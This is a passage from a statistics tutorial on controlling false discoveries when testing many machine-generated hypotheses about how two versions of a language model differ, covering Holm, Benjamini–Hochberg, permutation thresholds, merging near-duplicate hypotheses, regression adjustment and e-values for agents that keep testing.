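The FDR is an average over the list, and the errors are concentrated among the weakest findings. In the 200-hypothesis example, about 10 percent of the accepted list is false, but a hypothesis that only just passes has about a 24 percent chance of being false. If the company would withdraw the new version over a single finding, a 10 percent FDR for the whole list is the wrong standard for that finding. The company should instead apply Holm's method to all 200 hypotheses, or it can treat the Benjamini–Hochberg list as leads and retest the six that matter on answers to new prompts. The retest needs a correction for only six hypotheses, so the first threshold in Holm's method would be 0.0083 instead of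 0.00025.

Selecting hypotheses from an accepted list can also raise the share that are false. Katsevich and colleagues give a toy example with six accepted hypotheses, one of them false. Some of the six are more specific versions of others, just as "adds a warning about mixing medicines" is a more specific version of "adds a warning". An analyst who keeps only the most specific ones drops three true hypotheses, which doubles the false share from one in six to one in three. This can happen because a specific claim may be false when the general one is true, so choosing specific claims tends to favor false ones.

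*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proves that a user can pick the important discoveries and keep the same FDR if the choice is independent of the p-values. The example from Katsevich and colleagues shows how hard that condition is to meet. Choosing the findings that concern the medical team is probably harmless, unless the proposer wrote worse hypotheses about medicine. A list accepted under Holm's method doesn't have this problem, because if the whole list probably contains no errors, any part of it probably contains none either.

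Katsevich and colleagues also propose a correction, Focused BH, for people who know in advance how they will filter. It divides the expected number of false acceptances by the number of hypotheses left after filtering. If the company's filter cuts the six accepted hypotheses to three, the estimated false share at t = 0.057 becomes 0.57/3, or 19 percent, and the company has to use a smaller t.

### How many tests to count

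All these methods depend on the number of tests, which is easy to undercount. Here is how the count might grow:

| What the company does | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Has the proposer write 200 hypotheses | 0 |
| Drops 80 and rewords 30 after rereading the discovery answers | 0 |
| Tests the remaining 120 on the test answers | 120 |
| Tests 20 of them in the opposite direction too | 140 |
| Tests the 120 again on a second set of prompts and accepts any that pass on either set | 260 |

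The Bonferroni threshold is now 0.05/260, or 0.00019. The 80 dropped hypotheses don't count, because the company never compared them with the test answers.

The second set of prompts adds to the number of tests because a hypothesis can pass on either set. If the company accepted only hypotheses that passed on both sets, a false one would be less likely to be accepted, and the second set would require no extra correction. Similarly, a company that doesn't know which version should use more slang can run both one-sided tests and count them as two, or run a single two-sided test.

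A hypothesis reworded after it fails needs a place in the count as well as new test answers. (Some methods let people add hypotheses while testing is under way, under rules fixed beforehand.)

Repeating the whole procedure also adds chances for error. If the company compares two identical models three times, each time with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and reports whichever run found something, the chance of a false report is about 14 percent. Picking a run is tempting because results vary. Dunlap and colleagues warn that running VibeCheck again can produce different vibes and different results. Pope and colleagues avoid picking a run by reporting the average and spread. When they studied the model with ten edited facts, an average of 41 of 135 hypotheses passed on one set of prompts over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.

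Statisticians call the set of tests that share one correction a family. Tests in a smaller family reach significance more easily, so researchers have an incentive to keep families small. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for signs of reasoning that a model does not write out, groups its tests "by their claims, not by convenience". Its main claims rest on sixteen tests, one for each combination of two software backends, two models and four datasets. The paper corrects these sixteen together. Seven were significant at 0.05 before correction and six after Holm's correction. The one that lost significance was a negative control, a task on which the researchers expected a score near zero.

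Other papers group their tests into smaller families. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tests whether models respond differently to cues in Indian languages, and applies Holm's method separately to 24 tests on harmful prompts and 24 on harmless ones. The chance of any false positive is at most 5 percent in each group, but can be as high as 10 percent across both. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how much people's writing and models' writing vary over time. It applies Benjamini–Hochberg at 5 percent to each of 30 families of 20 tests, one for each combination of model, measure and prompt level, for 600 tests in all. If there were no real differences, one or two of the 30 families would still be expected to contain findings, all of them false.

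A workable rule is to put two tests in the same family if either one passing would support the same conclusion. For the conclusion "the new version behaves differently", the family is every test of every hypothesis on every set of prompts. If the medical team and the design team each receive their own list and make their own decisions, two families are reasonable, as long as nobody merges the lists and quotes the 10 percent for the combined list.

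### From 3,296 discoveries to 13

Zhong and colleagues (2023) combined selection with correction. Their system produced 3,296 discoveries from 675 comparisons between sets of texts, and each had passed the system's 0.001 filter on the exploration half of the data. Checking them all with crowdworkers would have been too expensive, so they picked 21 by hand. They wanted discoveries that were relevant to the goal of the comparison, represented typical uses, needed no expert knowledge to judge, and were likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts.

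Crowdworkers then judged texts from the held-out half for each of the 21 hypotheses, for a total of about $1,500. At that rate, judging all 3,296 would have cost roughly $235,000. Zhong and colleagues ran a one-sided test on each of the 21, applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent, and reported 13 discoveries with a cutoff of about 7 percent.

The cutoff seems slightly too generous. The thirteenth discovery, that ABC News headlines mentioned disasters and crimes more often in 2010 than in 2014, has a p-value of 0.0703, which is above its threshold of 13/21 × 0.10 = 0.062. The standard method would therefore have kept 12 discoveries, and Holm's method at 5 percent would have kept 7.

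Correcting for 21 tests was enough because Zhong and colleagues chose the 21 without using the held-out texts. They looked for discoveries likely to pass, but they judged this from the verifier's scores on the exploration half. For a false hypothesis, those scores don't predict chance differences in the held-out half, so its chance of a held-out p-value below 0.05 was still at most 5 percent. If they had scored all 3,296 hypotheses on the held-out texts and then picked the best 21, they would have had to correct for 3,296 tests. Only one of the published p-values would have survived that correction, the 0.00001 for women mentioning children or family more often than men.

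The 10 percent applies only to the 13 reported discoveries. Zhong and colleagues tested only 21 of the 3,296 discoveries on held-out texts and did not choose those 21 at random, so we can't conclude that 13/21, or 62 percent, of the 3,296 are true. To estimate that share, they would have needed people to check a random sample of discoveries, which would have used much of the budget on irrelevant ones.

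Choosing hypotheses in advance by cost, relevance or prior knowledge is legitimate for the same reason. It is often worthwhile because testing 21 hypotheses instead of 3,296 raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.000015 to 0.0024.

### What current systems do

Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis on held-out prompts and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5 percent within each of three prompt collections, which supply 135, 50 and 15 hypotheses. If two models were identical, the chance of at least one false report would be about 5 percent per collection and up to 15 percent overall. A language model then reads the accepted hypotheses and summarizes their common themes, such as "reduced factuality". The themes are easier to read than the hypotheses, but the correction does not cover them. Pope and colleagues have not tested the themes and name this as a next step.

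Madras and colleagues measured the effect of adding a correction to discovery methods that lack one. They used half of a fixed number of queries to run an existing discovery method and the other half to test its hypotheses on new queries. They then applied a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that works however the tests are related. It uses e-values, an alternative to p-values in which large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. With a target of 10 percent, false discovery rates fell from between 40 and 95 percent to around the target. The number of true discoveries fell by 36 percent on average, partly because only half the queries were left for discovery.

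For each hypothesis, Kempf and colleagues report how often the behavior appears on 500 held-out prompts and how often it points to the predicted model when it does. They do not test individual hypotheses for statistical significance or correct for the number of hypotheses, but the published figures are enough for a rough test. One experiment compared a Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gives harmful advice applied to 17 prompts and was right on all of them, which has a probability of about 0.000008 if it had a 50% chance of being right on each prompt. A different method proposed that the copy promotes aggressive growth strategies, among other things. That hypothesis also applied to 17 prompts but was right on 14, which gives a p-value of 0.006.

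The second method generates 40 hypotheses, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00125 and the growth-strategy hypothesis fails. It would pass Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent, because at least two others from the same method have smaller p-values and the third-ranked threshold is 0.0075. It is a reasonable lead but too weak to support a public claim about the model, which a reader can't tell from its 82 percent accuracy alone. Kempf and colleagues publish confidence intervals for the average over a method's hypotheses, which they need to compare methods, but these intervals don't show how reliable any single hypothesis is.

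VibeCheck uses the same cutoff of 0.05 for a vibe's average score however many prompts and vibes it tests, so the chance that a false vibe passes depends on the number of prompts. If the judges see a difference on 60 percent of prompts, a vibe on which the models don't truly differ scores at least 0.05 in the expected direction about 7 percent of the time with 500 prompts and about 0.2 percent with 2,000. VibeCheck also adds hypotheses by searching again, for three rounds by default, on the answers that its earlier vibes failed to tell apart. Dunlap and colleagues do check the final set by measuring how well the vibes together predict which model wrote an answer to a held-out prompt. Good predictions show that some of the vibes are real, but not which ones.

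### When the p-values are wrong

Every correction assumes that the p-values are valid, meaning that a false hypothesis has at most a 5 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05, a 1 percent chance of one below 0.01, and so on. They are not valid if a verifier makes more mistakes on one version's answers than on the other's. With 5,000 answers from each version, the false 5-point rise in slang was 6.4 standard errors from zero, which would pass a Bonferroni correction for a hundred million tests.

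Suppose the verifier is biased to this degree on 20 of the company's 190 false hypotheses. With that much data, the company will detect all 10 true ones. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent will accept about 33 hypotheses, of which about 23, or close to 70 percent, are false. Only correcting the measured rates with human labels can reduce that share.

Testing on discovery data does similar damage, and the result can still look reassuring, as the 3,296 discoveries show. The system of Zhong and colleagues generates 60 hypotheses in each direction per comparison, or 81,000 across 675 comparisons. If all of them were false and the p-values valid, about 81 would have passed the 0.001 filter. Since 3,296 passed, the Benjamini–Hochberg estimate of the share of these that are false is 81/3,296, or 2.5 percent.

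That estimate is unusable, because the p-values came from the data that suggested the hypotheses and from a verifier that often exaggerated differences. For example, one discovery described a cluster of poems as using vivid imagery and metaphors. The verifier gave it a validity score of 0.45 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶³), but crowdworkers reading held-out poems gave it 0.09 (p = 0.025). Zhong and colleagues also picked 21 discoveries partly because they looked likely to pass, and 8 of them did not make the final list. Some of the 8 may be real differences that fewer than 200 texts could not confirm, but with a false share of 2.5 percent, we would expect far fewer failures.

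## Correlated and near-duplicate hypotheses

The company's 200 hypotheses overlap. "Uses headings", "includes a table" and "gives longer answers" tend to be true of the same answers, so if the new version gives a few more long answers by chance, all three p-values shrink. This correlation can invalidate the error-rate guarantees of some multiple-testing corrections. Overlap also distorts the company's report, because ten accepted hypotheses may describe a single change.

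### When the tests are correlated

Suppose all 200 hypotheses are false. If they are independent, about 10 will pass a threshold of 0.05, and rarely fewer than 4 or more than 16. If they are all paraphrases of one claim, none pass in 95 percent of runs and all 200 pass in the other 5 percent, so the average is still 10. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent would accept none of the paraphrases in 90 percent of runs and all of them in the other 10 percent. Its false discovery rate is then exactly 10 percent, but a company that runs the procedure once could still accept 200 false hypotheses.

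Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively dependent. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), a paper on brain imaging, explains that a small p-value for one false hypothesis must not make small p-values for the others less likely. Paraphrases and related predicates usually meet this condition. A list that contains both "uses bullet points" and "answers in a single paragraph" may not, because a sample that happens to have more of one will tend to have less of the other.

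The Benjamini–Yekutieli method works under any dependence. It runs Benjamini–Hochberg with the target divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. *A more practical approach for the Benjamini-Hochberg FDR controlling procedure* (2015) approximates this sum as ln m + 0.577. For 200 tests the sum is 5.88, so a target of 10 percent becomes 1.7 percent, and the smallest p-value must be below 0.000085 instead of 0.0005. Bonferroni at 5 percent requires only 0.00025. In the earlier example with 10 true hypotheses among 200, Benjamini–Hochberg found 3.4 of the true ones and Bonferroni found 1.6, while Benjamini–Yekutieli would find about one.

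*Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) attributes this loss of power to guarding against the worst possible dependence. A few opposed predicates in a list of 200 are far from that case. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves a bound for Benjamini–Hochberg that avoids the logarithmic factor when the tests are negatively dependent, though a tighter bound may be possible. Plain Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable choice for a list of leads.

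### A threshold from shuffled labels

Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence, but they are stricter than necessary when hypotheses overlap. The company can instead measure how much its own tests overlap, using a method that goes back to the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young:

1. For each test prompt, toss a coin and swap the labels "old" and "new" if it lands heads.
2. Recompute z for all 200 hypotheses with the shuffled labels and write down the largest.
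3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Use the value that only 5 percent of these maxima exceed as the threshold for the real data.

Each swap moves a whole answer, including its headings, tables and length, so the shuffled data have the same correlations as the real data. Because the shuffled labels are random, the maxima show how large the biggest of 200 correlated z-values gets by chance. The verifier's decisions don't change, so it doesn't need to be rerun for each shuffle. If there are ten answers per prompt from each version, one coin toss must decide whether all ten are swapped.

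For 200 independent tests, the z threshold is about 3.5, the same as Bonferroni's. If the list consists of 20 distinct claims with ten paraphrases each, the threshold falls to about 2.8. A real difference with an expected z of 3.5 then has a 76 percent chance of passing instead of 50 percent.

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a version that works in steps, like Holm's method. After accepting some hypotheses, the company recomputes the maxima over the remaining ones, which lowers the threshold, and repeats this until no more pass. Their method can also limit the chance of k or more false findings, for a k chosen beforehand. To do this, the company records the k-th largest z in each shuffle instead of the largest. With 200 independent tests, k = 5 allows up to four false findings and lowers the first threshold from 3.5 to about 2.3.

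### Testing thousands of preset concepts

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) applies this method to thousands of hypotheses at once. The hypotheses come from a sparse autoencoder, a program trained to split a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Carlson runs each text through the model and records which features become active, so each feature works like a predicate that is true or false of a text.

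In one example, Carlson reanalyzes a survey experiment on inflation. Some participants had read an expert's account that blamed rising prices on pent-up demand after the pandemic, and the next day they explained inflation in their own words. Carlson tested 5,420 concepts on 758 responses and set the significance thresholds using random weights instead of shuffled labels. Each respondent gets one random number, which multiplies that respondent's deviation from the average on every concept. This preserves the correlations between concepts.

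| Experiment | Responses | Concepts tested | Findings, k = 1 | Findings, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| News articles about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Reasons for a political opinion | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, Bonferroni gave 97 findings. Allowing for the correlations added only 9, and tolerating up to four false findings added 56 more. In the second experiment, Bonferroni and k = 1 gave the same three findings.

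The share of false findings that k = 5 allows depends on the length of the list. Four false findings would be 2.5 percent of 162 but 24 percent of 17. Carlson also gives a rule that limits this share. With 162 findings at k = 5, the company could add the 13 next-strongest and still have 95 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of the 175 are false, because (4 + 13)/175 is 9.7 percent. Under the same rule, the company could accept none of the list of 17.

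The theory behind these thresholds holds only for small k, and there is no general rule for how small k must be. Carlson suggests checking this by giving the texts random group labels, which makes every finding false, and raising k until the procedure returns many more findings than k allows. On the political-opinion data, that did not happen until k was above 1,700.

A preset list of concepts exists before anyone sees the data, so the company needs no discovery half and knows the number of tests, unlike with a proposer that writes whatever it notices. Suppose the company tested 5,420 concepts on 850 of its 1,000 prompts and kept the rest for checking descriptions, as Carlson does with 10 to 20 percent of each dataset. Under the assumptions used earlier, and with a Bonferroni threshold, it could detect a difference of 7.7 points four times out of five. With 200 freely written hypotheses and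 500 test prompts, the figure was 8.5 points, because losing 350 test prompts reduces power more than testing the longer list does.

It also catches things people leave out. The original inflation study sorted responses into 16 hand-made categories. Carlson found that the expert account also increased mentions of greed and of President Biden taking office, which those categories missed.

But this approach can only find concepts that are on the list, and many of those are very narrow. One of the three findings in the news experiment was the word "a" or "an" before "result". A preset concept is unlikely to capture "adds a warning nobody asked for", which depends on the prompt, or "agrees to help and then leaves out the essential step". A language model also has to put each concept into words after the test, and those descriptions need checking. The two approaches suit different questions, and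 a company that uses both should correct for all the tests together if it merges the lists.

### Thirty paraphrases of one finding

Carlson's findings include duplicates. Three of the 128 findings in the email experiment involve the same stock greeting, "I hope this email finds you well", and four in the inflation experiment involve the war between Russia and Ukraine. Language models also propose near-duplicate hypotheses, such as the two versions of "rude staff" that Zhong and colleagues reported.

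Suppose the company accepts 33 hypotheses, of which 30 are paraphrases of one true finding and 3 are unrelated and false. The share of false hypotheses is 3/33, or 9 percent, which meets a 10 percent target. But the list contains only four distinct claims, and three of them are false.

Paraphrases also make false hypotheses more likely to pass, because each paraphrase that passes raises the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. Suppose the proposer writes 30 paraphrases of a true claim, about a difference so large that all of them pass, along with 170 independent false hypotheses. At a 10 percent target, the company will accept about three false hypotheses on average, compared with about 0.2 if the proposer had written the true claim only once. Bonferroni and Holm largely avoid this problem, because accepting a paraphrase doesn't change the Bonferroni threshold and barely relaxes Holm's.

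### Ways to merge duplicates

The simplest way to handle near-duplicates is to compare their wording, either by counting shared words or by asking a language model to combine similar entries. Dunlap and colleagues have a model condense VibeCheck's proposals before testing. But when they compared human answers with those of GPT-3.5, the ten main differences still included "longer, more informative responses", "more thorough & detailed responses" and "more comprehensive responses". All three matched the same item on a list made by human readers.

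Embeddings catch more near-duplicates. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Carlson uses embeddings to group the descriptions of accepted concepts and shows only the best-described concept from each group. Two descriptions count as close if they are more similar than 99 percent of pairs, so about 1 percent of pairs count as close whether the list has many duplicates or none.

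Pope and colleagues compare hypotheses by their scores on a shared set of answers, ignoring the wording. The verifier scores each answer under every accepted hypothesis, and they calculate the correlation between each pair of hypotheses' scores. A clustering program then sorts the hypotheses into three to eight groups. To represent each group, they take the half of its members that correlate best with the rest and pick the one that best separates the two models.

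The table shows what to expect from each method.

| Pair of hypotheses | Shared words | Embeddings | Verifier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions rude staff" and "mentions staff being rude" | merges | merges | merges |
| "is more thorough" and "covers the question in depth" | misses | merges | merges |
| "uses formal language" and "uses informal language" | merges wrongly | often merges wrongly | keeps apart |
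| "uses headings" and "is longer than 200 words" | keeps apart | keeps apart | may merge wrongly |

Verifier scores are the best guide to whether two sentences pick out the same answers, but they can also correlate because both features are more common in one version. Suppose headings and closing questions each appear in 10 percent of the old version's answers and 60 percent of the new version's, and are unrelated within each version. Their correlation across all the answers is still 0.27. The company should therefore calculate the correlation within each version's answers separately. The scores of Pope and colleagues rate how well an answer fits one model or the other, so the scores of any two hypotheses that separate the models well will tend to correlate, whatever the hypotheses describe.

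The limit of eight groups reflects how much a reader can be expected to look at, so the number of groups does not estimate the number of distinct changes. In the comparison of a Llama model with its reasoning-trained version, about 146 hypotheses passed across three prompt collections.

Pope and colleagues' system can also reduce repetition while it generates hypotheses. After the first ten, it periodically groups the existing hypotheses by embedding, has a model summarize their themes, and tells the proposer to look for something else.

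### Merging before or after the test

If the company merges duplicates before testing, the statistics need no adjustment. It can use the verifier's existing decisions on the discovery answers to group the hypotheses, then choose one from each group. If 200 hypotheses shrink to 60, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 0.00025 to 0.00083, and a 10 percent false discovery rate refers to 60 distinct claims.

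The drawback is that the company must choose representatives before seeing which hypotheses the data support. Katsevich and colleagues point out that the best choice often depends on the data. "Adds a warning about mixing medicines" is more informative than "adds a warning", but applies to fewer answers and is harder to confirm. A company that keeps only the specific version may miss a true finding that the general version would have shown.

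Merging near-duplicates after the test allows every version to be tested, but the false discovery rate then no longer applies to the final list, as in the example with 33 hypotheses. Focused BH, a correction by Katsevich and colleagues, fixes this if it counts groups instead of hypotheses. In the example with 30 paraphrases, the company would again accept about 0.2 false hypotheses on average instead of three.

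Their proof for positively dependent tests requires that accepting more hypotheses never reduces the number of groups. Clustering the accepted hypotheses afterwards can violate this, because a new hypothesis that resembles two groups may merge them. If the company fixes the groups using the discovery answers, each new acceptance either adds a group or leaves the count unchanged, so the condition holds.

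Merging findings is safer after a test that limits the number of false ones, because merging can't create new false findings, though it can raise their share. If Carlson's 162 findings were merged into 40 groups, four false findings left unmerged would rise from 2.5 to 10 percent of the list.

### More formal, or only longer?

Two predicates can mean different things and still reflect one change. Suppose the company confirms that the new version's answers are more often longer than 200 words, and also more often formal:

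| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 150, of which 90 formal (60 percent) | 300, of which 180 formal (60 percent) |
| Short answers | 350, of which 70 formal (20 percent) | 200, of which 40 formal (20 percent) |
| All answers | 500, of which 160 formal (32 percent) | 500, of which 220 formal (44 percent) |

Tested alone, formality has V = 0.12 and z of about 3.9, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 200 tests. But the two versions are equally formal within long answers and within short answers. The new version is more formal overall only because it writes more long answers, which are more formal than short ones.

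With several overlapping predicates, a regression does this comparison for all of them together. The company fits a formula that predicts which version wrote an answer:

log odds(new) = a + b₁ × long + b₂ × formal

Each coefficient measures how much a predicate helps when the other is already known. When formality is the only predicate in the formula, its coefficient is 0.51 (standard error 0.13). When length is added, the coefficient for formality falls to 0 (standard error 0.15), and the coefficient for length is 1.25. The company should report one change, in length, and mention that formality comes with it.

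The 12-point rise in formality is still real, and users will notice it. Showing that length causes formality would take an experiment, such as holding the length of the answers fixed. The result also depends on how well the company measures length. If the new version's long answers are much longer than the old version's, a word count is better than a yes-or-no cutoff at 200 words, because with the cutoff, part of length's effect will be wrongly attributed to formality.

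Regression cannot separate the effects of near-duplicate hypotheses. If two predicates have a correlation of 0.95, each coefficient's standard error is roughly three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, and both may look unimportant even though together they matter a great deal. The company should merge duplicates before running the regression. It should also use the discovery answers to decide which regression to run, because controlling for length, for example, changes "more formal" into "more formal among answers of equal length", which is a new hypothesis and must be counted as a separate test.

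VibeCheck fits two regressions on all its trait scores, one to predict which model wrote an answer and one to predict which answer users preferred. It reports a coefficient and p-value for each trait. Dunlap and colleagues warn that the second regression is hard to interpret, because users may seem to prefer an engaging answer when they like it for its accuracy.

In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) build such adjustments into the search for hypotheses. They cite the finding that talk of national parks predicts a US politician's party, mainly because public land is unevenly spread across states. One of their methods subtracts each group's average from the data before looking for differences, and gives small groups extra weight. They tested it on summaries of bills in Congress after planting differences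 in a few topics. When those topics were rarest in one of the two collections, its hypotheses matched the planted differences with an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for a search that ignored topic and 0.68 for an ideal search.

The subject of the prompt can't mislead the company in this way, because both versions answer the same prompts, but it can hide a difference. If the new version is more formal on legal questions and less formal in casual chat, the two changes may cancel and leave V near zero. Subtracting averages doesn't fix this. Xu and colleagues use a second method that lets each predicate's effect differ between groups. In their tests with reversed differences, only this method recovered them.

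Another way to handle correlated predicates is to use knockoffs, which are fake copies of the predicates. Each fake has the same correlations with the other predicates as its original but no connection to the outcome. All the originals and fakes go into one regression. A predicate counts as a finding if its coefficient is larger than its fake's by a wide enough margin, and the number of fakes that exceed their originals by the same margin gives an estimate of how many findings are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to 512 features of a small language model and selected 129 as related to the sentiment of film reviews, at a 10 percent false discovery rate. Enkhbayar's version needs more texts than predicates and a good model of how the predicates vary together. Near-duplicates weaken the method because their fakes are almost identical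 to the originals.

### A summary is a new hypothesis

After merging, using a language model to condense the accepted hypotheses into a few themes can produce claims broader than the hypotheses themselves. Suppose the company has confirmed that the new version adds warnings about mixing medicines, recommends seeing a doctor and declines to suggest doses. A model might summarize this as "the new version is more cautious", but the new version may be no more cautious about money or law.

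Bundled hypotheses, which make several claims at once, make the problem worse. The long hypothesis that Pope and colleagues accepted about the reasoning-trained Llama model could have passed solely because it mentions step-by-step analysis. It also claims that the original model endorses problematic statements, which resembles one of their published themes, that the original model sometimes endorses harmful stances. Other accepted hypotheses may support that theme, and readers can check because the summarizing model has to cite its sources by number. But if a cited hypothesis is a bundle, its individual claims haven't been tested separately.

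The company can rewrite each theme as a predicate and test it as a new hypothesis. It needs answers to new prompts for this test, because the themes depend on which hypotheses passed on the old test answers.

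## Controlling errors when the search continues during testing

The methods described so far assume that the company fixes its list of hypotheses, collects the test answers and runs each test once. An agent, a language model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, usually tests a hypothesis, reads the result, collects more answers or rewords the hypothesis, and tests again. Ordinary p-values are then not valid, because the agent decides when to stop and may test a hypothesis on answers that helped to shape it.

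### Stopping when ahead

Suppose an agent tests a false hypothesis on 100 new prompts and reports a finding if the p-value is below 0.05. Otherwise, it adds 100 prompts and tests all the prompts collected so far, repeating this up to 500 prompts. The chance of a false alarm is 5 percent with one check, about 13 percent with five, and about 17 percent with ten.

With no limit on the number of prompts, the chance of a false alarm rises to 100 percent, because z drifts up and down as data accumulate and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on website experiments, simulates several stopping policies with up to 10,000 observations. Each policy produced false alarms at more than twice the stated rate.

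This habit is easy to fall into with language models because an analyst can query them at any time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that publishing an analysis plan in advance gives little protection when the author could already have run the analysis on the same model. The remedy in its title is to register the plan for a model that nobody can query yet. The company could do the same by committing to its tests before the new version exists, but it could not then include hypotheses suggested by the new version's answers.

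### Testing again on the same answers

Rewording a failed hypothesis and retesting it on the same answers biases the result more than it seems to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and used half for training and half as held-out data. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was larger in size than one standard error in each. About 500 attributes pass this check by chance, and the analyst combined 500 of them into one classifier. It was right more than 63 percent of the time on the held-out half but only half the time on new data, as expected with random labels.

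The analyst had checked every step against held-out data. But the first check let information about the held-out half into the classifier, so the second check was no longer independent. The same thing happens in Kaggle data-analysis competitions, where participants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on one test set. A final round on unused data often shows that the earlier scores were too high. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the textbook remedy, using new data for every step, divides a fixed dataset by the number of steps. With the company's 500 test prompts, an agent that takes 20 steps would have only 25 prompts for each step.

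Their alternative is a procedure called Thresholdout, which controls access to the held-out data and limits what the analyst learns from them. The analyst submits a quantity, such as the share of answers with slang, and Thresholdout compares its values on the training and held-out data. If the values are close, it reports only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. In the noise experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50 percent.

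With the constants in Thresholdout's proof, validating 200 quantities to within 10 points, with 95 percent confidence and allowing for a single failure, takes about 1.5 million held-out records. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 records, but 500 prompts are far too few by either standard. Thresholdout suits large datasets that nobody can add to, such as old chat logs. A company that can query its own models will usually do better to collect new answers for every test. This avoids reusing data, but it does not prevent the errors that come from stopping a test as soon as the results look favorable.

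### Evidence as money won in a fair game

E-values solve the stopping problem. In a betting game based on the unrequested warnings, a player starts with $1. On each prompt where only one version adds a warning, the player bets 30 percent of their current money, at even odds, that it was the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.3 and a loss by 0.7. If the new version adds warnings no more often than the old one, the game is fair or unfavorable, so the player will have at most $1 on average. In the running example, the new version alone warned on 70 prompts and the old version alone on 30, so the player ends with 1.3⁷⁰ × 0.7³⁰, or about $2,100.

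That amount is an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Nobody can profit on average from a fair game by choosing when to leave it, so the agent may check after every prompt and stop at any time. When the null is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so an agent that reports a hypothesis as soon as its e-value reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on that hypothesis.

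The player must fix each bet before seeing the outcome, and a poor bet earns less. On the same 100 prompts, betting 10 percent each time would have produced about $33, and betting 60 percent about $224.

Agents run many kinds of tests, and designing a game for each is laborious. A general formula turns any valid p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the company chooses in advance. With κ = 0.5 this is 0.5/√p. A smaller κ amounts to a bolder bet, with more to gain from a small p-value and more to lose from a large one.

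| p-value | e-value with κ = 0.5 | e-value with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 50.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The agent can multiply the e-values of successive batches. With κ = 0.5, three batches of new prompts that each give p = 0.01 yield 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows that the product of independent e-values is an e-value, and that the average of any e-values is too, even if they are dependent. Multiplication also works if the agent decides to continue after seeing the earlier results, provided that each new e-value still averages at most 1 given those results. A batch of new prompts meets this condition. A second test on the same prompts doesn't, because the agent has already seen their results.

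This freedom weakens the evidence. Testing the three batches together, once and with the sample size fixed in advance, would give a p-value of about 0.00003, but an e-value of 125 converts directly to a p-value of 1/125, or 0.008. The formula for converting p-values to e-values also loses evidence. The p-value for the warnings, 0.00004, converts to an e-value of about 80, whereas the direct bet earned $2,100.

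### The e-BH rule

An agent that tests many hypotheses also needs a correction for their number. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg method and called the result e-BH. The company ranks the hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest and finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (α × k)

where K is the number of hypotheses tested and α is the target false discovery rate. It then accepts the top k.

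Suppose two hypotheses have e-values of 125, all the others are near 1, and the target is 10 percent. If the agent tested 20 hypotheses, the threshold for k = 2 is 20/(0.1 × 2) = 100, and both pass. If it tested 40, the threshold is 200, and both fail. If only one hypothesis had an e-value of 125, it would fail even among 20, because the threshold for k = 1 is 200.

e-BH gives the same result as running Benjamini–Hochberg on the values 1/e, but unlike Benjamini–Hochberg it needs no assumption about how the tests are related. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a proof of a few lines. If the rule accepts R hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most α × e/K. Each false hypothesis on the list adds 1/R to the false share. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. There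 are at most K of these and each averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most α. Averages add up in the same way whether the hypotheses are unrelated or paraphrases of each other.

When the company has a fixed list and tests it once, p-values are usually the better choice. In the example with 20 hypotheses, Benjamini–Hochberg would accept two hypotheses with p-values of 0.01. An e-value of 100 from one batch requires a p-value of 0.000025 with κ = 0.5, or 0.0004 with κ = 0.2. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH typically finds no more than Benjamini–Hochberg when the e-values are converted from p-values. But e-BH has an advantage when the agent keeps collecting data or the tests depend on each other in unknown ways.

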